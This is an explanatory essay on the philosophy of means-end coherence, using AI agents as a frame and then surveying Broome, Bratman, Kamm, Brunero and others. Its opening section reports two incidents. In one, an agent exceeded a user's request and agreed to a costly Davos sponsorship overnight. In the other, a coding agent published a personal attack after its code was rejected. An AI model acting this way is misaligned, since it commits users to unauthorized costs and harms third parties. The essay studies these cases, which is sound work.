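# Does intending an end mean intending the means an AI agent chooses for it?

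## What is intended when a goal is given to an AI agent?

Means-end coherence is a norm of practical rationality, which concerns what people intend and do. A person violates it when she intends an end, believes that this requires her to intend a certain means, and does not intend that means. For example, she might intend to be in Geneva by noon and believe that she will get there only if she decides to catch the seven o'clock train, yet not intend to catch it. Something is wrong with her plans, whether or not going to Geneva is worthwhile. It is hard to say exactly what is wrong, and the philosophers John Broome, Niko Kolodny and Kieran Setiya disagree about what the norm requires and whether it is a real requirement at all.

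Usually the person who intends an end also picks the means. With an AI agent, the user sets the goal, and the agent, an AI system, chooses and carries out steps towards it, often without checking back. The user may learn of the steps only afterwards, and it is then unclear in what sense, if any, they were hers.

### The Davos sponsorship

On 19 March 2026 the New York Times published a report by Cade Metz on AI agents that included the story of Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up. As *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells it, Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept that night, the agent contacted people with links to the forum and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By the time he woke, it had gone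 beyond his request and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

A second account, CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, also draws on the Times but reports that the agent landed Heyneman a speaking slot for $30,000. This difference matters somewhat because, if the money bought the slot, the agent had found a way to get exactly what he asked for, whereas a sponsorship is less directly linked to a slot. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Both accounts paraphrase what Heyneman typed, so readers cannot tell from them whether he mentioned a budget.

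Heyneman was an experienced user of AI agents. Hoffman (2026), in *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail*, interviewed him for the news site Semafor that January, after Swiss police had detained and released him over an odd-looking prototype he had left unattended at a party. Heyneman told Hoffman that he had run the coding tool Cursor's agents 43,000 times in the previous year. AI had written the prototype's code in a programming language he did not know, and a technical expert working with the police had to explain the code to him.

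### Ends, means and unfinished plans

An intention is a settled commitment to do something or to bring something about. A desire is weaker, since many founders would like to speak at Davos but haven't resolved to do it. A prediction also differs from an intention, because a traveller can foresee that a trip will tire her without being committed to getting tired. A person's end is what she intends, and a means is an action or step that helps to bring it about. Heyneman's end was a speaking slot or, failing that, meetings. The agent's messages were a means to that end, and the sponsorship was supposed to be another.

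A means is necessary if the end cannot come about without it. Heyneman could not achieve his end unless somebody at Davos agreed to see him or put him on a stage. Other means are merely sufficient, because they would bring about the end but something else might too. The sponsorship was at best sufficient for getting him into the event, since he got in for a fraction of its price. Neither account settles whether he could have had a speaking slot for less.

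When he typed his request, then, Heyneman had an end and hardly any means. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, built a theory of intention around this very ordinary condition. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A partial plan settles an end but not all the steps, and a subplan fills in some of the missing steps. The following year he and two AI researchers turned the theory into a design for an artificial reasoner. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a person who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore and puts off deciding which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. They call such a plan structurally partial. (A plan can also be partial in time, as when someone has planned her morning and left part of the afternoon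 blank.)

Leaving plans unfinished is sensible because no planner, human or machine, can compute everything at once or foresee what will change. Detailed plans for the far future are mostly wasted effort. Endless reconsideration is wasteful too, so Bratman and colleagues want plans to be reasonably stable once adopted. Such a planner settles the end early, keeps it unless something significant comes up, and works out the rest along the way.

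The plan affects her thinking even in outline. Once she has decided to read a certain book today, she can stop considering everything she might do with the day and work out how to get the book. She can also set aside options that conflict with reading it. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) writes that partial plans "pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems, and guide action."

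Bratman and colleagues hold, however, that a planner must fill in a partial plan as time goes by. Her subplans must become at least as extensive as she believes necessary to carry the plan out, or the plan becomes means-end incoherent. She need not add them all at once. A person who intends to read the book today can rationally leave the choice between the library and the shop open at breakfast, but if she still hasn't chosen when both are about to close, her plan becomes means-end incoherent.

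Filling in a plan can also create new conflicts. Suppose she plans to spend all her cash at lunch. That plan is inconsistent with buying the book with cash, but not necessarily with buying the book, since she could use a card. Similarly, Heyneman's intention to speak at Davos was compatible with his finances, but an intention to pay 24,000 francs to speak there was not. The 1988 design includes a "compatibility filter" to catch such conflicts by comparing each proposed option with the planner's existing plans before the planner deliberates about it. Such a filter can only compare an option with plans and beliefs that the system has on record. Heyneman, the only person who knew what he could afford, was asleep, so unless he had already told the agent, it had nothing to compare the price with.

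### How an AI agent fills in the plan

Yao describes how an AI agent carries out a user's instruction. The agent breaks the instruction down into subgoals, then selects and runs tools, such as a web search, a piece of code or a messaging service. It evaluates the results, may revise the subgoals in response, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal or stops. A request to book the cheapest flight to a conference can thus lead the agent to search several airlines, compare prices and pay for a ticket without further input from the user.

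Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a more everyday example. Someone asks an AI agent to find and buy a cinema ticket for a certain evening. Without further prompting, the agent might check what is showing in town, read reviews, consider what it has learned about her tastes, and buy the ticket. They observe that, for now, the people who operate such systems mostly specify the goals, while the systems are free to form subgoals and carry out plans. Much of the value of AI agents comes from this arrangement, just as a driverless taxi would be of little use to a passenger who had to dictate its every action.

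In Bratman's theory, a subplan is something that the planner herself adopts, so the woman who settles on MasterCard now intends to pay with her MasterCard. When an AI agent settles on a sponsorship, nobody need have adopted that means. Saying that the user has a partial plan and the agent supplies the subplans is therefore fair as a description of who works out what, but the agent's choices need not be subplans in Bratman's sense. Yao, who uses Bratman's theory to sort out legal liability, denies that current AI systems share intentions with their users, and holds that the sponsorship was never part of a plan about means that Heyneman and the agent had in common.

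Not every step an AI agent takes is a means to the user's end. Yao's test is whether a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connects the user's objective to the step "in ordinary means-end terms". The Davos sponsorship passes if the record of the negotiation contains such a chain, however unwelcome the sponsorship was. In an incident from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after its proposed code was rejected. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and write blog posts. The attack does not seem to have helped with any of these tasks, and Yao classes the writing of it as a drift away from the operator's objective. The sponsorship is more instructive about means-end coherence because it plausibly did serve the user's end.

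### Three senses of "the user's own"

The plainest way for a means to be the user's own is for the user to intend it, which is a matter of the user's psychology. As far as anyone has reported, Heyneman did not think of a sponsorship during the night, let alone commit to buying one. Somebody might reply that he intended something broader, such as "whatever it takes to get me a slot", and that this included the sponsorship. It is hard to say how far such a general intention extends, and the facts of the case do not settle the question.

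A means might also be the user's own in the sense that coherence requires her to intend it or give up the end. This requirement concerns how her attitudes fit together, and it can apply to a means that she has not adopted and would hate to adopt. It also depends on what she believes. While Heyneman slept, he presumably had no beliefs about any sponsorship, so he was not incoherent for not intending one. In the morning, he would have had to either intend a sponsorship or give up his end only if he had come to think that there was no other way to get a slot or a meeting.

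Finally, a means might count as the user's doing, much as a letter that a secretary signs for her employer may count as the employer's. In this sense, the means is something other people may attribute to the user and hold her to. The organizers seem to have thought the agreement bound Heyneman to some extent, since they threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay. Yao disagrees, arguing that Heyneman had authorized the agent to arrange access to Davos, and that such a general request should not authorize a five-figure commitment. Authority to act for another person has its own rules, which do not simply follow that person's intentions. Yao points out that a user may authorize broad outreach while intending only a speaking slot or some meetings.

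A means can count as someone's own even if he has no view of it, as the code in Heyneman's prototype shows. He could hardly have intended particular lines in a language he did not know, but the device was his, and he was the one who sat down with the expert to account for it.

Small changes to the Davos story show how the three senses differ. Suppose Heyneman had woken up to an offer instead of an agreement, and had believed that the sponsorship was his only way to get a slot or a meeting and that it would go ahead only if he decided to pay. If he still intended to get a slot or a meeting but had not decided to pay, coherence would require him to intend the payment, give up the end, or stop believing that paying was the only way. Until he decided to pay, he would not intend the sponsorship, and nobody would have bought anything in his name.

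Suppose instead that he is rich and likes publicity. He knows of cheaper ways to get in, but he likes the idea of his company's logo on a banner, so he tells the agent to buy the sponsorship. He intends this means, even though he could have chosen another and still been coherent.

In another version, he had given the agent written authority months earlier to sign contracts worth up to 50,000 francs, and had forgotten about it. An agreement the agent made overnight would plausibly count as his doing, though he neither intended nor needed it. In yet another version, he went to bed planning to buy the sponsorship himself in the morning, and an investor, unasked, bought it for the company during the night. The result is what he intended, but the purchase was the investor's act.

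### Passing on intentions and passing on reasons

People use the saying "whoever wills the end wills the means" to express two ideas, one about intentions and the other about reasons, so the two are easy to confuse.

Transmission of intention is the idea that someone who intends an end also intends the means, or is committed to forming that intention. Suppose a burglar intends to rob a house tonight and believes he can get in only by deciding to break a window. He has no good reason to rob the house, so the robbery gives him no good reason to break the window. If intention transmits, he is still committed to breaking it as long as he intends the robbery, because the commitment comes from his intention, whether or not he has good reason for it.

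Transmission of reasons is the idea that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it. If a woman has an infection that an antibiotic would cure, she has a reason to get well, and on this view she therefore has a reason to take the antibiotic. This holds even if she has been ignoring the infection and intends nothing about it, in which case she has no intention to get well that could carry over to taking the antibiotic.

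A reason can also be outweighed by other reasons, as hers might be if the drug had terrible side effects. Bratman therefore distinguishes the transmission of reasons from a related principle that Benjamin Kiesewetter defends, which concerns what a person ought to do all things considered. In the Davos case, whatever reason Heyneman had to speak at the forum may have given him some reason to sponsor it. The price was a reason against sponsoring, and he said he could not pay it. These reasons do not settle whether he committed himself to the sponsorship by asking for the slot.

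## What does means-end coherence require?

The saying that whoever wills the end wills the means can be read as a rule that people should intend the means to their ends. Philosophers have had to narrow this rule more than once, because its simpler versions imply that some people are irrational when they are not.

The norm has to mention what a person believes about the means to her ends, rather than just the actual means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone intends to drink a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her plan to mix the contents with tonic is bad, but it is coherent because it fits what she believes. Similarly, a traveller who has never heard that she needs a visa is not incoherent for having no intention to get one, even though the border guards will turn her back.

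### Necessary means only

Suppose someone intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there, but does not intend to fly. There is nothing obviously wrong with her plans, because she may intend to go by sea, which she believes is cheaper. She believes that flying is sufficient for getting there, but not necessary. A norm requiring her to intend every means she thought sufficient would require her to book both a flight and a sea passage for the same trip. Brunero makes the same point about a donation to charity in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. He could post a cheque or put cash in the donation box. If he intends to post the cheque, it is not at all irrational for him not to intend to use the box.

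Other requirements may still govern the choice among sufficient means. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, holds that rationality also requires people to intend whatever they believe is the best means to an end they intend. Someone who intends to fly to Alaska, even though she thinks the boat is better in every way, would violate that requirement but not means-end coherence, since flying will also get her there.

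### Means that will come about anyway

The norm is too strong even when it is limited to means that a person believes necessary. A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing the patient pain. She can coherently intend to remove the tooth without intending the pain, because she believes that she will get the tooth out whether or not she intends to hurt anyone. She presumably doesn't believe the same about using her instruments, which won't pull the tooth by themselves, so she would be incoherent if she intended to remove the tooth but didn't intend to use them.

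Someone might object that the pain is an effect of pulling the tooth and not a means, since it does nothing to loosen the tooth. Brunero treats a similar example this way in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*. He supposes that he intends to grade fairly and believes that he can't do so without hurting some students' feelings. The hurt feelings are an expected side effect, and he needn't intend them. If he also believes that he will grade fairly only if he intends to blind the papers, so that he can't see whose they are, then he must intend to blind them or change one of his other attitudes.

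Broome's example of a neighbour's donkey avoids this objection. Someone intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and correctly believes that she has to wake at six to do it. But the donkey's braying wakes her at six every morning, and she expects it to do so tomorrow, so she can intend to fly to Venice without intending to wake at six. In Broome's earlier version, the Queen has to be awake at six to catch a plane at ten, but she will be awake anyway because she is getting up at five to feed the corgis.

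But waking up happens to a person, so perhaps the norm need only be limited to things that she does. Broome rules this out with a case from the moral philosopher Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine and believes that the dose needed will also kill the patient, though she does not intend the death. She also intends to admit a new patient, but there are no spare beds and she can't move living patients out, so she believes that she can admit someone only by killing someone. Killing a patient is something she does, and it would free a bed. Yet she can coherently intend to admit the new patient without intending to kill anyone, because she believes that she will kill a patient anyway. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, knows of nobody who denies that people in such cases can be rational.

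The traveller and the doctor each believe that their end depends on the means, but not that it depends on their *intending* the means. Núñez uses this difference to explain the verdicts. Their beliefs leave open that the end could come about without that intention, so those beliefs put no pressure on them to form it.

### Means that can wait

Means-end coherence requires a person who intends an end to intend the means only if she believes that she has to intend them now. Suppose a beginning graduate student intends to earn a doctorate and believes that once she has finished her dissertation, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. It isn't clear that she is incoherent if she doesn't intend to submit it yet, because she may trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on Setiya for this example, also cites Joseph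 Raz's remark that opportunities for means-end incoherence may be very rare.

A clear case of means-end incoherence takes some work to describe. Brunero imagines that he intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that to do so he must intend to register online, yet he doesn't intend to register. If he had only just learned of the rule, he might deserve a grace period, since people need time to update their attitudes, though he doubts that anyone can say precisely how long it should be. If registration were open for another week, he could reasonably trust himself to do it later. To rule out these excuses, he stipulates that he has known about the rule for a long time, that other people have pointed out the problem to him, and that registration is about to close.

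### Broome's Instrumental Requirement

Broome's book *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) contains a version of the norm that takes all these cases into account. He calls it the Instrumental Requirement. Rationality requires of a person that, if

- she intends, at a certain time, that *e*;
- she believes at that time that *e* would fail to come about if *m* did, and would fail for that reason; and
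- she believes at that time that *m* would fail to come about if she herself did not intend it then, and would fail for that reason;

then she intends, at that time, that *m*.

The letters stand for propositions, such as "the Queen catches the plane at ten" for *e* and "the Queen is awake at six" for *m*. An end can therefore be a state of affairs as well as an action.

The formula includes "then" so that it doesn't count the student as incoherent, since she doesn't believe that she needs the intention yet. It includes "herself" because people can fail to recognise themselves under a description. Suppose a club member believes that a form will go in only if the treasurer intends to sign it, but has forgotten that she is the treasurer. She isn't incoherent for not intending to sign.

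Broome's 2005 formula lacked the phrase "for that reason" and required only a belief that *e* is so only if *m* is so. The dentist has that belief about the pain, because she expects no extraction without it. But she doesn't believe that the extraction would fail for lack of pain, since the tooth would still come out if the patient somehow felt nothing.

The third condition is the "up to you" clause. In Broome's terminology, a means is up to a person if it would fail to come about because she did not intend it. The test is what she believes would happen if she did not intend the means. The traveller would still expect the donkey to wake her at six if she did not intend to wake then, so she doesn't believe that waking is up to her. If she did not intend to buy a ticket, she would expect not to have one, assuming that nobody else is going to buy it for her. She therefore believes that buying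 the ticket is up to her, and she has to intend to buy it as long as she intends to fly and believes she needs a ticket.

Broome's phrase "up to you" is slightly misleading, because it concerns whether the person's intention is needed for something to happen, not whether she has control over it. In ordinary English, something is up to you if you get to decide it. The traveller could avoid waking at six by wearing earplugs, and the doctor could avoid killing her patient by withholding the morphine. But neither outcome is up to them in Broome's sense, because each would happen without an intention aimed at it.

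The clause also depends on her beliefs. Suppose the donkey dies in the night. The traveller may now oversleep unless she intends to wake at six and sets an alarm, but she doesn't know this, so she is unlucky rather than incoherent. If she had learned before going to bed that the donkey wouldn't wake her, coherence would have required her to intend to wake at six, give up Venice, or come to believe that something else would wake her. The news would have left her end and her timetable the same and changed only her expectation that the step would happen without her intending it. The user of an AI agent may have the same expectation about the steps the agent takes.

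Brunero uses a more compact formula. If a person intends an end and believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, then rationality requires her to intend that means. This combines Broome's two beliefs into one. The two formulas agree in ordinary cases, but they can differ in cases like the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she then drinks it. If she intends to get the money and believes she will get it only if she intends to drink the toxin, Brunero's formula requires her to intend to drink it. Broome's doesn't, because she doesn't believe she has to drink anything to be paid. Brunero says his formula needs refinement.

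Both formulas forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which attitude must change, a feature philosophers call wide scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement that a person with this combination violates some requirement. Philosophers disagree about which requirement it is and whether she ought to obey it.

### Bratman's fuller demand

Bratman requires only that a planner fill in the steps of her partial plan by the time she needs them, so he can also excuse the student for not yet intending to submit her paperwork.

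Bratman's version differs from Broome's when no single means is necessary. The reader who still hasn't chosen between the library and the shop at closing time believes that either would do, so she doesn't believe that going to one in particular is necessary. The Instrumental Requirement therefore doesn't require her to intend either trip in particular. It may require her to intend to go to one or the other, but she can have that intention and still be undecided between them. On Bratman's version she is incoherent, because she believes that her plan now needs a destination and it doesn't have one.

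Bratman also sets means-end coherence alongside norms of consistency and stability. The review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, for Bratman, a planner must be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must make sense given her beliefs. The review describes these demands as more elaborate than a bare requirement of means-end consistency.

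The demand for stability makes a practical difference. Someone who drops every end as soon as the means become tiresome never violates Broome's Instrumental Requirement, because she always gives up the end before she has to intend the means. Bratman's theory explains why she would still be a hopeless planner, while Broome's requirement covers only one way plans can go wrong.

### Kamm's argument that a rational agent need not intend the means

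Kamm challenges a principle that philosophers had mostly taken for granted. It holds that if a rational person intends an end, believes that doing something is a necessary means to it, and does not abandon the end, then she intends that means. In one of Kamm's counterexamples, someone at a dinner intends to open the wine and needs a corkscrew, which she knows is on the dessert tray she is about to carry in. She can intend to bring in the dessert and open the wine without intending to bring in the corkscrew. She might even refuse to make the slightest extra effort to get one.

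The side effect plays a larger role in another of Kamm's examples, the Party Case, which Liao examines in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. Some people want to throw a party to have fun, but not if they will have to clean up alone. They foresee that their friends will feel indebted to them and will help. Kamm holds that they throw the party *because* their friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. On her view, they don't intend the indebtedness, even though they wouldn't have thrown the party without it.

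Kamm applies the same distinction to a harder case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a track that loops back towards them, where it will stop only because it hits a man sitting on the loop. Kamm argues that the bystander could divert the trolley because it will hit the man, yet not intend to hit him. She borrows three tests for intention from Bratman. Someone who intends a result looks for means to it, tries another way if one fails, and rules out intentions that conflict with it. The bystander needn't look for ways to hit the man or be willing to give the trolley an extra push if it would otherwise jump over him, and could consistently try to rescue him.

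Liao finds the distinction plausible for the party but not for the trolley. Kamm has to say that whoever diverts the trolley aims only to prevent a collision from the front. Liao replies that anyone who wants to save the five wants to keep the trolley from hitting them from any direction, and the collision with the man on the loop serves that end. He also thinks two of the tests are too strict. Suppose that at a party a man's mortal enemy asks him for a tray of nuts, and the man notices that his enemy is deathly allergic to them and passes the tray. The man intends to kill his enemy, even though he had not been looking for ways to do it and won't try another way if the enemy decides not to eat the nuts.

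Kamm's simpler cases are enough to refute the principle she attacks, but they don't refute the Instrumental Requirement. Its "up to you" clause exempts the doctor and the diner, because both believe the means will come about without their intending it. Broome uses the doctor to show why he needs the clause. It also exempts the people in the Party Case, who expect their friends to feel indebted whether or not they intend it. Kamm and Liao disagree about what people in such cases intend and how much that matters morally. Even if Liao were right that someone who relies on a side effect intends it, it wouldn't follow that coherence requires her to intend it.

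The cases also don't show that a person can intend an end without intending any of the means. The diner still has to intend to pull the cork. An exemption may last only as long as the plan it depends on. If the patient's pain subsides and the doctor puts the morphine away, she will no longer believe she is going to kill a patient anyway. She will then have to intend to kill someone, stop intending to admit the new patient, or come to believe there is another way to free a bed.

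### Núñez on beliefs short of certainty

Núñez accepts the lesson of the "up to you" clause and suggests extending it to the norm against intending two ends that one believes to be incompatible. In an example adapted from Bratman, a video-game player has a gun in each hand and two targets. She knows that hitting either target will end the game before she can hit the other, but shooting at both improves her chance of winning. Some philosophers think that she can rationally intend to hit each of them. Núñez's norm would allow this, because it forbids her to intend a second end only if she believes that *intending* it would prevent the first. She might miss a target she intends to hit, so intending to hit one doesn't guarantee missing the other.

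His challenge to means-end coherence itself concerns the strength of the person's belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone believes that the only way to arrive on time is to steal a neighbour's car, which she is unwilling to do. She also thinks there is a very small chance she could make it by bike. She can have this doubt and still believe she needs the car, because people believe many things without being certain of them. If she intends to arrive on time and doesn't intend to steal the car, she is incoherent according to the usual formulas. But getting on the bike and hoping for the best seems perfectly sensible.

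Whether it is sensible to plan as if a belief were certainly true depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the belief is to be true. A walker may believe that a mushroom is edible and still be right to leave it out of the soup. Similarly, the cyclist may believe that she won't make it by bike and still be right not to plan as if that were certain, because the alternative is theft.

One reply is that she can rationally have the *goal* of arriving on time, but not the intention. An argument of Brunero's challenges this reply. Brunero describes a man who wants to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch and doesn't know whether he will manage it. The man believes he will lift it only if he bends his knees, but he doesn't intend to bend them. He seems incoherent. The philosopher Gilbert Harman would say that the man intends only to *try* to lift the log. But the man can try without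 bending his knees, as he did last time, when he failed. If he intended only to try, nothing would be wrong with his plans. Brunero concludes that means-end coherence applies to goals like this one too, even when the person hasn't settled that he will achieve them. If so, calling the cyclist's punctuality a goal doesn't help her, because the goal conflicts with her belief about the car just as the intention did.

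Changing the condition about belief looks more promising. Defenders of the norm could apply it only to people who, when they plan, treat it as settled that they have to intend the means. The cyclist doesn't treat this as settled, so she would be coherent. A person who had ruled out the bike and every other alternative, and still intended to arrive on time without intending to steal the car, would be incoherent. If defenders required certainty instead, the norm would hardly ever apply, because people are certain of so little.

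### Tenenbaum's theory of action

The standard norm starts from intentions and covers only necessary means. Sergio Tenenbaum drops both assumptions in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). His theory starts from intentional action. A person pursuing an end, such as writing a book, reasons from that pursuit to further actions, which may be sufficient for the end or merely contribute to it. If she realises that she can't achieve all her ends together, she gives up at least one of those in conflict. Tenenbaum holds that no other basic principles govern instrumental rationality. At a minimum, he thinks, it is irrational to pursue an end while knowingly taking *none* of the means that would suffice for it.

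On this view, the traveller who goes to Alaska by boat isn't irrational, since the boat is a sufficient means. Someone would be irrational if she was pursuing the end of getting there, knew that either the plane or the boat would do, and took neither. Under Broome's requirement, she doesn't have to intend either one.

Brunero likes the wider coverage but objects to the theory on both points. His swimmer has decided to race tomorrow and has done nothing about it yet. The swimmer is already irrational if he doesn't intend to register, but he doesn't seem to be pursuing anything that Tenenbaum's principles could apply to. Tenenbaum has a possible answer, because he allows that actions can have gaps. Someone who checks the cat between turning on the oven and whipping the eggs is baking a cake the whole time. Tenenbaum thinks a gap can also come at the start, so a person who forms the intention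 to paint a fence has in a minimal sense begun. Brunero replies that the swimmer might never take any steps towards the race. There would then be no larger action for the gap to be part of, although the swimmer may well have been irrational. Brunero suggests counting intentions about the future as starting points alongside actions, which he thinks Tenenbaum could do without giving up much.

His objection about sufficient means involves a department chair, Principled Patty, who is pursuing the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but it violates her moral principles. Instead she lobbies the dean's advisers and works on a detailed request, without being sure that this will succeed. She is knowingly failing to pursue the only means she knows to be sufficient, and she doesn't seem irrational. (If she also believed blackmail to be necessary, she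 would be incoherent by the standard norm.)

Tenenbaum's remarks on similar cases suggest that Patty's end should be understood as *trying* to get a hire, for which lobbying is sufficient. Brunero finds this unconvincing. Patty would say that she is pursuing a hire. If she succeeds, an observer could reasonably describe her lobbying as part of getting one, and Tenenbaum would have to reject that description. The change also weakens Tenenbaum's principle about incompatible ends. In Patty's department, the chair automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire, so she can't get a hire and stay off the committee. But she can *try* to get a hire and stay off the committee, so the principle would no longer forbid her to pursue both ends.

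The reply may also count too many people as rational. The mathematics department is giving up a post, so Phobic Patty could get her logician by walking to Mathematics Hall and picking up some paperwork. She has an intense phobia of the building, so she lobbies the dean's advisers instead. She is as unwilling to take the sufficient means as Principled Patty is. If unwillingness is enough to change a person's end from achieving something to trying to achieve it, both of them are rational, but Phobic Patty seems irrational.

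Brunero thinks the difference is that Principled Patty has good reasons for refusing the means and Phobic Patty doesn't. To apply a theory of sufficient means, we would then have to judge people's reasons as well as compare their attitudes. The Instrumental Requirement avoids this by covering only necessary means, but it therefore leaves open most choices about how to achieve an end.

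## Does intending an end commit one to the means?

A burglar who intends to rob a house, and believes he can get in only by deciding to break a window, seems committed to breaking it. It is less clear what that commitment is. Perhaps he doesn't really intend the robbery unless he also intends to break the window. Perhaps he does intend the robbery, and rationality therefore requires him to intend to break the window. Or perhaps rationality only forbids him to intend the robbery and believe he must decide to break the window without intending to break it, in which case he could also comply by giving up his intention to rob the house.

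These are the constitutive, narrow-scope and wide-scope readings of the commitment. They differ most clearly when someone has a bad end, or a good end that turns out to need a bad means. For brevity, the examples all assume that the person believes that the means is up to her, in Broome's sense, and that she has to intend it now.

### Kant's dictum

The saying about willing the end and the means comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he writes that "whoever wills the end also wills" the necessary means within his control, "in so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Kant calls this claim analytic, which for him means that the concept of the subject already contains the predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains being unmarried. Willing the means would then be part of willing an end, so someone who didn't will the means would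 never have truly willed the end.

Almost all modern commentators avoid reading Kant's claim that whoever wills an end wills the means literally, according to *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, partly because the claim would then seem false. A man can will to be healthy without willing to exercise if he doesn't know that exercise is good for him. He can also will to build muscle, know that he has to exercise to do it, and stay in bed out of laziness. Commentators therefore take Kant's remark about reason to mean that a fully rational person wills the means to her ends, and everyone else ought to. The paper instead defends a literal reading, on which the remark is about knowledge. On this account, a person who wills an end wills to do whatever is necessary to bring it about. Once she knows that exercise is necessary to build muscle, she doesn't count as willing to build muscle unless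 she wills to exercise.

On the constitutive reading, the man in bed may wish he were stronger, but he doesn't intend to build muscle. People do sometimes talk this way. If a friend said for years that she intended to write a novel, and never intended to write a page of it, the people around her would eventually conclude that she only liked the idea. But on the constitutive reading, every lapse, even one that lasts a single morning, means that the person doesn't intend the end, so nobody could ever be means-end incoherent.

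In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe how this result can undermine the norm. If a genuine requirement must be possible to violate, and nobody can violate this one, then it isn't a genuine requirement. *Against All Reason?* sets two tests for any norm of this kind, reasonable expectation and possible violation. The paper finds versions of the norm that pass each test, but none that passes both.

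The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, agrees that people must be able to violate a requirement of reason. She argues that rationalists can't explain how the instrumental principle motivates anyone, and that empiricists can't explain how it guides anyone. In her view, its authority comes from the agent's autonomy. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains that for Korsgaard, to choose an end is to accept a "law", a general principle about which features of one's situation give one reason to act. Accepting it also commits one to taking the necessary means. Korsgaard thinks people must be able to make this commitment and not follow through, because otherwise nothing would distinguish their choices from psychological forces acting on them.

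On Korsgaard's view, willing an end includes being *bound* to take the means, but not actually taking them. So the man in bed can really have willed to build muscle. The view allows that someone can be incoherent in this way, but it requires a demanding theory of choice.

Wallace accepts that people must be able to fail to follow through, but he doubts that choosing always involves accepting a principle about reasons. A lecturer may decide to go to the beach without believing that the surf and sand give her any reason to skip her class. If deciding to go meant accepting that she ought to, she wouldn't be acting against her own judgement, and this kind of weakness of will would be impossible. Wallace concludes that people can commit themselves to ends they don't endorse. The lecturer could presumably still be incoherent, for example if she knew she had to drive to the beach and didn't intend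 to.

Korsgaard also argues that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it requires them to have certain ends. Broome's requirement doesn't depend on any such ends.

On a more modest constitutive view, intending an end requires only a disposition to be coherent. In Kiesewetter and Worsnip's version, someone who is fully aware that she doesn't intend the necessary means, and isn't at all disposed to change any of her attitudes, arguably doesn't intend the end. People can then be incoherent as long as they have some tendency to correct it. Jonathan Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that even if nobody could have intentions without this disposition, that would at most be a reason to have it, and there can be reason to have a disposition without reason to exercise it every time. Views like this therefore don't explain what is wrong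 with being incoherent on a particular occasion, such as by staying in bed this morning.

### The man who means to hire an assassin

The narrow-scope and wide-scope readings both allow people to be incoherent. The difference between them is easier to see in symbols. Let E stand for "he intends the end", B for "he believes that he will achieve it only if he intends the means", and M for "he intends the means". R(...) stands for "rationality requires of him that ...". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if ..., then ...".

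- Narrow scope: (E ∧ B) → R(M)
- Wide scope: R((E ∧ B) → M)

The scope of the requirement is whatever is inside the brackets after R. In the narrow form, the requirement applies when someone intends the end and has the belief, and it requires only that they intend the means. In the wide form, the requirement covers the whole "if ..., then ..." sentence and applies to everyone, whatever their ends.

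Under the narrow form, if E and B are true of someone, it follows that R(M) is too. Philosophers say that the requirement to intend the means *detaches* from the conditional.

In an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Zach intends to hire an assassin to murder his wife, and he believes that to do so he must pay the assassin. Under the narrow form, rationality requires him to intend to pay. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend to pay. But surely he ought not to, and forming a murderous plan can't have changed that. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, because Zach would create an obligation for himself just by intending something. An impartial adviser who knew all the facts would tell him to call off the murder. Still, Schroeder thinks something is wrong with Zach if he keeps the plan but doesn't intend to pay, however long and clearly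 he thinks about it.

Defenders of the narrow form can deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that Kolodny draws this lesson from bootstrapping. Denying this avoids the conclusion that Zach ought to intend to pay, but not the claim that rationality requires him to. But if he comes to his senses and calls off the murder without ever having intended to pay, it is hard to believe that he has failed to do something rationality required, as Way argues about such cases in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*.

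Schroeder himself distinguishes two senses of "ought". Given what is going on in Zach's mind, he *subjectively* ought to pay, though objectively he ought not to. The narrow-scope reading is still defensible in the subjective sense, but then it doesn't imply that a good adviser would recommend paying.

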